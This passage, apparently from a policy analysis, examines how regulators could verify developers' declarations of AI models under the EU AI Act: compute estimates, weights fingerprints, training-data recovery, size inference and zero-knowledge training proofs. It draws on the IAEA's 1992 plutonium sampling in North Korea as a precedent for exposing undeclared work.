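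The main objection comes from the Act's wording. Its article on scope mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Pistillo fills this gap with a recital, but recitals can only help interpret a provision, not override it. The Act also exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim that exemption for a model that helps its researchers. Pistillo thinks the claim would fail if the research served a product, and draws a comparison with EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments more leniently than product development.

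Pistillo calls the question open, and the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Pistillo's reading seems better for a highly capable model used daily at a European office. It is much weaker if the developer uses D only in California. The case for coverage would then depend on whether D's outputs are used in the Union or whether D is essential to something the company sells there. So a verifier who discovered D would need to find out who used it, where and for what before calling the developer's EU notifications incomplete.

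### Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants

Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and then fine-tune the trained model for different purposes. Requiring an entry for every version would make the list unmanageable, but requiring one only when a variant's own fine-tuning crossed the threshold would leave out almost all variants. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one per cent of the compute used in the main training run.

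The European Commission treats the main training run and everything the same developer later does with the result as one model. This is workable, but it lets a developer declare a harmless chatbot without separately declaring a version it has fine-tuned to break into computers. The developer must still assess risks throughout the model's life, including those of the dangerous version, but it doesn't have to list that version.

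Suppose an examiner obtains unlisted weights and shows that they descend from a declared model, A. Under the Commission's approach, if the same developer made them, they are part of A and the examiner has not found an undeclared model. Weights that descend from no declared model would be much stronger evidence of one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models because closely related models are so hard to separate. A declaration could likewise have one entry for each family and a shorter record of the variants that the developer puts to use.

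Under the Commission's rough test, an outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. This can leave it unclear who would have to notify. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total, 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the threshold, but the first company never reached the threshold and the second used slightly less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls its test indicative, so it could take a different view of a contrived case.

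### Models that exist to train other models

A developer may use D only to produce training data for C, or as C's teacher in distillation. This is common. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, which it had not released when the smaller ones came out. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

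EU rules count some of this work. When a developer generates private training data, the European Commission wants the compute used to generate it added to the new model's total, including compute for data the developer discarded. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100. But it need not count the compute used to train a distillation teacher. Suppose D took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and C took 8 × 10²⁴, including the compute used to generate its data. C is below the threshold and D is not for sale, so the developer might notify the Commission of neither. The Commission could reply that D was essential to a product, but its guidelines do not address the case.

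Casper and colleagues would count the teacher and the versions that the developer trained and discarded while making the final model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million but left out the cost of the stronger model from which it had distilled some of V3's abilities. Their approach closes the loophole, but a small model could then have a huge total and be subject to duties meant for the most advanced systems. To check completeness, a verifier needs only an entry for C that names D and a separate entry for D, not a combined total.

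### One run split between companies

Developers can also divide the work of training with others. Under the Commission's guidelines, training that a contractor does on a developer's behalf counts as the developer's own. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They would normally exempt openly available models that a developer gets free from outside sources, but suggest an exception for models the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.

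A developer might instead rent chips from several cloud companies. A threshold on the total compute used for a model would still count all of it. But each cloud company sees only its own share, so requiring these companies to report large customers could miss the run unless somebody combined their reports. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government evading a ban would spread training across many sites, perhaps with only a few thousand chips at each. A rule on large uses of compute would therefore have to specify whether "large" refers to a site, a customer or a project.

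### What each entry should contain

A clear rule is of little use if the entries are too vague to check. The EU notification centres on a compute estimate, given to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. For a model declared at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that allows an error of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP either way, which is more than enough to train another model above the threshold. Developers may also leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data, so some unexplained computing will be lawful.

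A declaration that a verifier could test would need at least these fields:

| Field | What the developer would state | What a verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A code calculated from the exact file of weights | The file that the developer later produces |
| Parent models | Every model whose weights it started from or merged in | Signs of descent in the weights, and the other entries |
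| Teachers | Every model whose outputs it trained on | Similarities in behaviour, and the other entries |
| Token count | How much text or other data the model processed in training | The declared compute and the size of the model |
| Compute | Total FLOP, with the number and type of chips and how heavily it used them | Chip records and the token count |
| Dates | When each stage of training began and ended | Activity at the data centre on those days |

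The fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. The developer could supply the hash on the day of the declaration and keep the weights secret until an inspection. If the developer then produced a different file, its hash would not match. The verifier needs the weights to show that two models are related, because even a lightly fine-tuned copy has a completely different hash.

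Erben and colleagues want developers to include hardware details when they report compute in their notifications. These details matter because a verifier can check little from a total alone. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report that auditors can examine, with a justification for every estimate and exemption, so a developer that left out its failed experiments would at least have to disclose the omission.

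The fields for parents and teachers help most to make a declaration complete, if the rules also require every model named in them to have its own entry or be an identified model from another developer. A verifier could then find some omissions, such as a teacher with no entry, just by reading the list. But if D never contributed to a declared model, it would not appear in any of these fields, even in an honest declaration of A, B and C.

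## Checking that a declared model matches its description

Suppose the developer has declared models A, B and C with all of these fields and has handed over a file of weights for each. The verifier first confirms that each file's hash matches the declared one. The other entries could still be false, and the verifier can check some of them much better than others.

### What the verifier can read from the file

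A file of weights consists of arrays of numbers, so a verifier can find the model's size by counting them. The shapes of the arrays also reveal most of the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect. Someone without the file can estimate the size from the architecture. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group fills gaps in its database of models, gives a rule for each common type of layer. For example, a layer that links each of 1,000 neurons to each of 4,000 others has about four million weights. Epoch AI's rules give 210 million parameters for the original transformer, a translation model from 2017 whose developers reported 213 million.

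Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into sections called experts and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The file gives the total number of parameters, but the number active for each token also depends on how many experts the software selects, which is a setting and not a weight. The verifier therefore has to run the model with the declared setting and confirm that it performs properly.

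The weights contain little information about dates. If a model can describe events of March 2026, its training cannot have ended in January, but the verifier can't infer from this when training began or how long it lasted. To check the entries for parents and teachers, a verifier has to compare models with one another instead of examining one file.

Even if every entry fits the file, customers may be using a different model. Gao and colleagues (2025), cited in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 did not match those of the weights Meta had published. A service may compress a model to save money, so a mismatch need not mean deception. A verifier that holds the declared weights can run the same comparison.

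### Recovering the training data

A developer might declare that it fine-tuned a model on 60 per cent medical text and 40 per cent computer code. Nobody can recover the training data from the weights, except for passages that the model has memorised. But the data moved the weights in particular directions, and two recent methods use those directions to infer what the data contained.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of each kind of data in a fine-tuning set, using the base model, the fine-tuned model and some labelled samples of each kind. It draws a path between the two sets of weights, to stand in for the unknown path that training took, and places 15 artificial models along it. At each point, it calculates how training on each sample would change the weights, and scores how strongly that change points towards the fine-tuned model. Samples of a kind that the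 developer used heavily should score higher. A small neural network then converts the scores into estimated shares.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the "kinds" were classes within a single dataset, such as the four topics in a collection of news stories. They fine-tuned both BERT and GPT-2 Small, two early language models with little more than 100 million parameters each, on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.4 for guessing that every class had an equal share. On GPT-2 Small, the method's error was therefore only about a third lower than that of the guess.

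A simpler approach, membership inference, tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, in this case by measuring how much better the fine-tuned model predicts the text than the base model does. When Huang and colleagues added up the results for each class, the average errors were 0.063 on BERT and 0.141 on GPT-2 Small. These errors were worse than WARP's overall, but membership inference did better than WARP on two of the four datasets for each model. WARP also used a small neural network trained on 32 other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, whose mixtures the researchers knew. An inspector would have to supply such models. Without that training, WARP's errors rose to 0.086 on BERT and 0.127 on GPT-2 Small.

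The worst limitation for an inspector is that the estimated shares always add up to one across the kinds of data the verifier thought to include. If the developer also used prohibited biological sequences and the verifier included no samples of them, the method would divide the whole training set among the permitted categories.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, also compare the original and fine-tuned weights, but then search a large collection of public web text for the documents that best account for the change. They test the selection by training a new model on those documents. On the news-topic task, the new model was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained on random documents and 88 per cent for the expert model they were trying to match. When the expert had been trained on a set of web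 documents called MSMARCO, the method cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, against 2.0 for the expert.

The method works even when the collection contains none of the real training data. That helps someone who wants to imitate a model, but it is a problem for a verifier, because a recovered document may only resemble the ones the developer used. If the search turned up papers on virology, the verifier would have a reason to ask questions but could not conclude from this alone that the developer had trained on those papers.

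Both methods need a base model to start from, so they apply only to fine-tuning data and not to the far larger body of data used to train the base model. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether WARP would work on modern large models, which go through several stages of training on dozens of kinds of data.

If the declaration includes the training data, as Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier can search it directly for prohibited material. The verifier then has to establish whether the developer used that data and nothing else. Membership inference could at best confirm that the model had learned from the supplied texts. The developer might still have left out data it wanted to hide, so the verifier would still need a way to detect omissions.

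### Why the weights do not reveal the compute

Training compute decides whether the EU's duties apply, and it is harder to check than size. Erben and colleagues give the usual formula for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. (C and D are quantities in this formula, not the models with those names.) The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

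The formula leaves out some details, such as the extra computation that long texts require, but it is accurate enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

Suppose a developer declares a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer really used 30 trillion tokens, the compute was 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer should have notified the European Commission.

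| | As declared | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Size of the file, at two bytes per weight | 140 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Further training changes the values of the weights but does not add any, so the file stays the same size. The verifier can confirm the number of parameters, N, exactly and still not know whether the number of training tokens, D, was above or below 23.8 trillion, the point at which this model crosses the threshold.

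The developer might not need to lie about its dataset. It could hand over and truthfully describe all the data, but conceal that it ran the data through the model twice. Epoch AI points out that the calculation has to include the number of passes, so two passes through 15 trillion tokens count as 30 trillion.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

A verifier can also estimate compute from the hardware:

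compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues say it is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 4,096 H100s would take about 45 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and about 89 days on 30 trillion.

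Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both estimates and compare them. In the example, if the records show 89 days of training, the hardware estimate is twice the one based on parameters and declared tokens. Honest estimates by the two methods can also differ by up to a factor of two when developers have to guess some of the inputs, so this gap does not prove cheating. The developer could also claim that its chips ran at 20 per cent utilisation instead of 40, which is low but within the normal range and would bring both estimates to 6.3 × 10²⁴.

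The study treats a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. That seems far too lenient near a threshold. The developer in the example needs to understate its figure by only a factor of two, and any understatement by a factor of more than 1.6 would mean the true figure was above the threshold. For smaller gaps, the regulator can ask for a fuller justification of each estimate, including the inputs. This should help, because the two methods give similar results when all the inputs are available, so a developer with complete records has less excuse for a twofold difference.

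The developer supplies the figures for both estimates, though, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them cannot detect fraudulent reports. A developer that invents a consistent set of records will pass, so the verifier needs at least some figures from another source. It can get the parameter count from the weights. Electricity use could give a third estimate, and a cloud company could report what it rented to the developer. That report would set only an upper limit on the size of the run, however, and would be less reliable if the cloud company had close ties to the developer or belonged to the same group.

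Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware estimate, because it covers every training technique and exposes fewer secrets. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because utilisation is often a guess. For a verifier that holds the weights, counting operations makes more sense for ordinary pre-training, the long first stage that produces a base model, because the weights establish the parameter count, one of the two inputs.

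The hardware estimate is better for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and a simple count of training tokens can leave it out.

### Working back from performance

More training generally makes a better model, so test scores give some indication of training compute. Epoch AI uses them when it knows little else about a model. It collects scores on many tests for models whose compute it knows, and for each test it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It can then use the curves to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. To check the fit, it leaves out some results and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It may also combine the estimate with what it knows about the developer's chips.

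Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this method for spot checks on models that supposedly fall well below the threshold. The method needs no confidential information, and it would also work on an undeclared model if the regulator could access it.

The curves hold only for developers that use compute about equally well. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading models from 2024, it fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Older curves also become misleading as algorithms improve, because newer models can reach the same score with less compute. Li compared 30 open models and found that, among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. A verifier using year-old curves could mistake a year's progress, about 24 points, for the effect of a much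 larger training run.

Some of that progress may come from larger training runs, since a developer can train a small model for longer. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) raise this possibility in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* about a similar finding, that models have been getting more capable per parameter. The verifier would have to separate the two causes but can't do so from the score alone.

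Distillation causes a larger error. DistilBERT nearly matched its teacher with 3 per cent of the compute, so an estimate of its training compute based on performance could have been about thirty times too high. Training on text written by a stronger model can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between performance and training compute, because a modest amount of further training can greatly improve an existing base model's reasoning. A model that has learned to reason at length may also score higher because it uses more compute while answering, which is not training compute.

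In each of these cases, an honest developer's model looks as if it took more compute than it did. A developer accused of under-reporting compute can therefore reply that it found a better method, and often this will be true. The reply can still help verifiers, because a developer that credits distillation can be made to name the teacher model.

The errors are also large compared with the differences a check needs to detect. Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database by their uncertainty. The 90 per cent range extends to a factor of three either way for the best grade, ten for the next and 31 for the most speculative. Even with the best grade, an estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be consistent with anything from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the compute for both the honestly and the dishonestly declared versions of the 70-billion-parameter model.

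### Estimating size without the weights

If a model is available only through a website or programming interface, the verifier cannot count its parameters, but researchers have tried to estimate the number from the model's answers. One approach relies on obscure facts, such as the year in which a small museum opened. A model can't deduce such a fact, so it has to store it, and experiments suggest that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

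Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used the answers of 93 open models to relate scores to size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90 per cent range extended to a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

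Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and attracted attention on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence then reran Li's code and found two serious faults. One was that the scoring system deducted a point for each wrong answer but, contrary to the paper's description, the code raised any negative total for a grade of questions to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, a leading model's few extra points correspond to a very large increase in size.

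The other fault was that nearly a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many of the ambiguous ones asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. After correcting both faults, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They take the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on choices of method, and they do not offer the new figure as the model's true size, though they think the basic idea is sound.

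Li largely agreed, replying that "no single point estimate is honest" because different scoring rules and sets of open models put GPT-5.5 anywhere between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion. The revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. The critics' figure is at the very bottom of the new range for GPT-5.5.

Removing the penalty created another weakness, because a model that declines to answer now scores no better than one that answers wrongly. With this scoring, the estimated size of Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and regards such estimates as lower bounds. A developer could make a model look smaller by training it to say "I don't know" more often.

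*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to establish only a minimum size for a model. The test gives the model short fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and measures how often it supplies the correct next word. Larger models tend to remember more, so the score can be used to estimate size. For 19 dense open models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić halves the estimate to get a cautious minimum. A second test looks for the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms, and the final minimum is the higher of the two results.

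The lower bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested, but they ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lower bound was 433 billion parameters.

A minimum is useful for exposing an understated parameter count. A developer that declared 50 billion parameters for a model with a minimum of 400 billion would have to explain the difference. But Nikolić assumes that nobody is trying to hide the model's size, an assumption an inspector cannot rely on. Nikolić accepts that a developer could make a model look smaller by training it to forget famous texts.

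Even a perfect estimate of a mixture-of-experts model's size could be a poor guide to its training compute, which depends on the parameters active for each token. The facts are spread across all the experts, and Li found that scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the active number. One Qwen model in Nikolić's tests has 397 billion parameters but activates only about 17 billion per token. A verifier that put the total into C = 6ND would overstate the compute more than twentyfold.

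### Proving how a model was trained

A developer could also produce evidence while training is under way. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a system in which developers would prove cryptographically that they trained a model as declared. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so the developer could keep its data and the details of the model's design secret.

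Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to an architecture, a dataset and a set of starting weights. During training, its chips calculate hashes of intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes these in a chain so that it can't later change one undetected. Equipment that the auditor trusts records hashes of the messages between servers, which makes it harder to invent a training run. The auditor then picks steps to challenge. For each one, the developer reloads its stored weights, repeats the calculation and produces a proof that the results match the published hashes.

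Such a record would expose the second pass through the data in the 70-billion-parameter example, because the extra steps would be part of the chain. The regulator could also require the developer to prove at regular intervals that total compute was still below 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would then learn that a model was about to cross the threshold without seeing how the developer had built it.

Researchers disagree about whether this is practical. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the estimate applies to older systems, which convert the whole calculation into a form of arithmetic that AI chips do not use. Their system would check the chips' own arithmetic on a sample of the work. They expect it to add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to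 $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that increase would come from making the chips give exactly the same result every time they repeat a calculation. These figures exclude the cost of generating the proofs.

These are projections for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and think a working demonstration is about 36 months away. Their design covers only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre, so it leaves out mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, both important to today's leading models. They argue that pre-training is the right place to begin because every later version of a model descends from it. The developer has to publish the first hash before training starts, so the system could not be used on existing models.

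If it worked, a proof could make the entry for model A close to certain, but it would not show whether the developer had also trained model D. The proof covers one set of starting weights, one dataset and one sequence of steps, so it would be equally valid whatever the developer did on other chips, or on the same chips a month later. The developer could hide D without breaking the cryptography, by publishing no hashes for it.

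A proof might not reveal D even if D had helped to make a declared model. Suppose D wrote part of the training data for model C. The developer could commit to that dataset and truthfully prove that it had trained C on it. The hash would fix the dataset's contents but would not show that D wrote some of them.

Proofs would still tell the verifier reliably how much computing went into the declared models. If the developer's chips could have done 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year and its proofs accounted for 3 × 10²⁵, the verifier could ask about the remaining 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to train another model above the EU threshold.

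## How samples of declared plutonium exposed undeclared work in North Korea

Checks on declared items sometimes expose undeclared work. In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found signs of such work by analysing plutonium that the state had declared. The case is the best precedent for the idea that analysing declared models could expose an undeclared one.

### The declaration of May 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, this was nearly five years late. In its first report, sent on 4 May, North Korea declared more than the IAEA had expected. Officially, inspectors had known only of a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small test assembly. The report added a working reactor at Yongbyon,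 two much larger ones under construction, a fuel plant and a "radiochemical laboratory".

The laboratory was in fact a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve used fuel to extract its plutonium. This leaves radioactive waste that still contains a little plutonium.

North Korea said that it had run the plant once, in the spring of 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods from the working reactor. According to the declared figures in Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), the rods contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the operators recovered about 90 and lost 40 in waste and equipment. That loss was high but possible in a new plant. The declared amount was far too small for a bomb, which can require up to 10 kilograms. North Korean officials also told inspectors that their scientists had separated a few grams in 1975, using fuel from the research reactor.

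Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium, the waste, and material left behind at various stages of the process. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, sealed cabinets where workers turned purified liquid plutonium into a powder. The operators cooperated, but they had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and North Korean officials said some operators received excessive doses of radiation as a result. Laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples with a technique developed for Iraq, which could detect a few million-billionths of a gram of plutonium. In *Presentations by David Albright* (2000), Albright said he thought this had surprised the North Koreans.

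### Dating the plutonium

Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into a different element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium starts with almost none and then accumulates it at a known rate. Albright's method for dating a sample amounts to

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241)

Here t is the number of years since separation and λ is the decay constant of plutonium-241, which Albright takes to be 0.053 per year. If a tenth of the plutonium-241 had decayed by the middle of 1992, the ratio would be 0.1/0.9 and the age about two years, which would fit the declared campaign. If only a twentieth had decayed, the plutonium would date from 1991, and if three-twentieths had, from 1989. (Physicists now use a slightly longer half-life for plutonium-241, which would make these samples a few months older at most.)

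The agency's measurements were consistent with plutonium separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990. Taking several samples was important because a single wipe with equal amounts of dust from 1989 and 1991 would have looked like plutonium from 1990.

The dates were open to one technical objection, because the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other. Removing plutonium would make the remaining dust look too old, and removing americium would make it look too young. But inspectors had also taken samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and these showed the same kind of inconsistency.

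### Comparing the plutonium with the waste and the fuel

The isotopes of plutonium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so if operators dissolve one batch of rods, the plutonium they recover and the traces they leave behind should contain the same proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241. In North Korea, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from its share in the declared plutonium, which implied that the operators had also processed other fuel.

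An IAEA official compared the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste to receiving two gloves of different colours, as the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis recounts in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*. There should be other plutonium somewhere that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium.

The agency also calculated from the plutonium's isotopes that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed. In a reactor, neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium-239 and then turn some of that into plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises with irradiation. More irradiation also produces more plutonium, so this finding too suggested that North Korea had separated more than it declared.

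According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with one another and with a single reprocessing campaign.

### North Korea's explanations

North Korea denied that it had separated any more plutonium. It said the waste didn't match because waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the agency had misjudged the irradiation by overlooking how unevenly the reactor had run. The control rods had slowed the reaction on one side of the core, and impurities in the fuel might have made it more uneven.

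The second explanation is physically plausible. Even in normal operation, fuel in the centre of such a core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge, so an inspector who doesn't know where a rod sat can easily misjudge its history. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how the reactor had operated, if accepted, could explain a few of the inconsistencies. But North Korea supplied few operating records to support that account.

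Officials found the glove-box measurements much harder to explain away. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), construction of the laboratory began around 1987. Somebody could have poured waste from 1975 into its tanks, but it is hard to see how that waste would have reached the glove boxes, where workers handled purified plutonium. An unevenly irradiated core also would not explain why the americium measurements showed three different dates.

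### Grams or kilograms

The samples were good evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium it had not declared, but they could not show how much. Every measurement was a ratio, and a speck of dust has the same ratios whether it came from ten grams of plutonium or ten kilograms. To calculate the quantity, inspectors needed two figures:

plutonium in the fuel = tonnes of fuel reprocessed × plutonium per tonne

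The isotopes gave a fair estimate of the plutonium per tonne of fuel, which Albright puts at 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms. At that concentration, the declared 130 grams would have come from about 450 kilograms of fuel, or roughly 70 rods. The samples did not show how many other rods the operators had dissolved.

Inspectors considered two possible sources of the extra fuel. Fuel from the research reactor might have given North Korea a few tens of grams of plutonium at most, while fuel from the larger working reactor could have given it several kilograms.

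American intelligence knew that North Korea had shut down the larger reactor for about 70 days in 1989. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and estimated that the shutdown was long enough to unload at least half of its 50-tonne core. That fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, from which the operators might have recovered 6 to 13, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The *NRDC Nuclear Notebook* reports estimates of 6 to 8 kilograms from the State Department and 8 to 9 from the CIA, while some foreign analysts estimated as much as 24. All these estimates assume that North Korea removed fuel during the shutdown, which the samples could not establish. According to Lewis, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

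### The two suspected waste sites

The amount of waste could have narrowed the range, because reprocessing more fuel produces more waste. Albright said in 2000 that the waste at the laboratory was consistent with the declaration. He was presumably referring to its quantity, because its isotopes did not match the declaration. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it declared, it must have put the extra waste somewhere else.

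American satellite photographs showed two possible waste stores. The first was outdoors and appeared to belong to the research reactor. Early pictures showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, much like a waste store beside Iraq's Soviet-supplied reactor. In later pictures, North Korea had covered it with earth and landscaped it. The second was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres from the laboratory. It had two storeys in early photographs, but workers had since piled earth around the lower one. Two trenches ran between the building and the laboratory, as if for pipes.

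Inspectors had visited the building briefly, under military escort, on 14 September 1992. They had to leave their instruments at a checkpoint, and the building appeared to have a single storey. Later information indicated another level below ground, and the agency asked to return and take samples from it. North Korea refused access to both sites. It said they were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country.

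The agency based its reply on the samples. Its own analysis of them had already raised doubts about whether the declaration was complete, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. Its position would have been much weaker with the photographs alone, because North Korea could dismiss them as American fabrications, as it later did.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, formally requested a special inspection of the two sites. Fischer describes this as the agency's first attempt to carry out a special inspection at an undeclared location. The Board backed the request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before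 it was due to take effect, but still did not allow the special inspection.

### What later evidence added

In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records. Lewis cites American officials who said an initial review had found no evidence of covert plutonium extraction before 1992. Albright called the records internally consistent and said they would be very hard to forge. The records count against the larger estimates, but they do not explain why the samples had three different dates.

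North Korea handed over documents to account for its plutonium. The pages carried traces of highly enriched uranium, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. The traces were a possible sign of a separate enrichment programme, but they alone could not show who had enriched the uranium or where. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes signs that an enrichment plant is operating at Yongbyon, which North Korea has never declared to the agency.

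In March 2023 North Korea began uncovering the buried outdoor store. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that demolishing or building over the store would make past activities harder to verify. In satellite images, the IAEA saw that the digging had exposed tanks for liquid waste and compartments for solid waste. This supports the agency's belief that the site was a nuclear waste store, but the images can't show what the tanks held or which reactor it came from.

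Inspectors have not been in North Korea since April 2009, and the agency still has not verified the 1992 declaration. The dispute Lewis described in 2008, over whether the 1990 campaign yielded closer to 90 grams or 9 kilograms of plutonium, is still unresolved.

### Why declared material revealed hidden work

Three conditions made the inference possible, the most important being a known physical law. Plutonium-241 decays at the same rate everywhere, so North Korea could question whether solvents had disturbed a sample but could not dispute the decay rate. The irradiation evidence was easier to dispute because it also depended on how the operators had run the reactor. A verifier of AI models would need a similarly dependable link between a model's weights and its history.

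North Korea's declaration was also detailed enough for inspectors to contradict. It specified the year, the number of campaigns, and the source and irradiation of the fuel. If North Korea had declared only that it possessed about 100 grams of plutonium, inspectors could not have used dust from 1989 and 1991 to contradict it.

Finally, inspectors had samples of waste and glove-box dust as well as the declared plutonium. With the plutonium alone, they could have dated it and compared it with the declared history of the fuel. But they needed the waste samples to show that the waste from producing that plutonium was missing, and the dust to reveal the other reprocessing campaigns.

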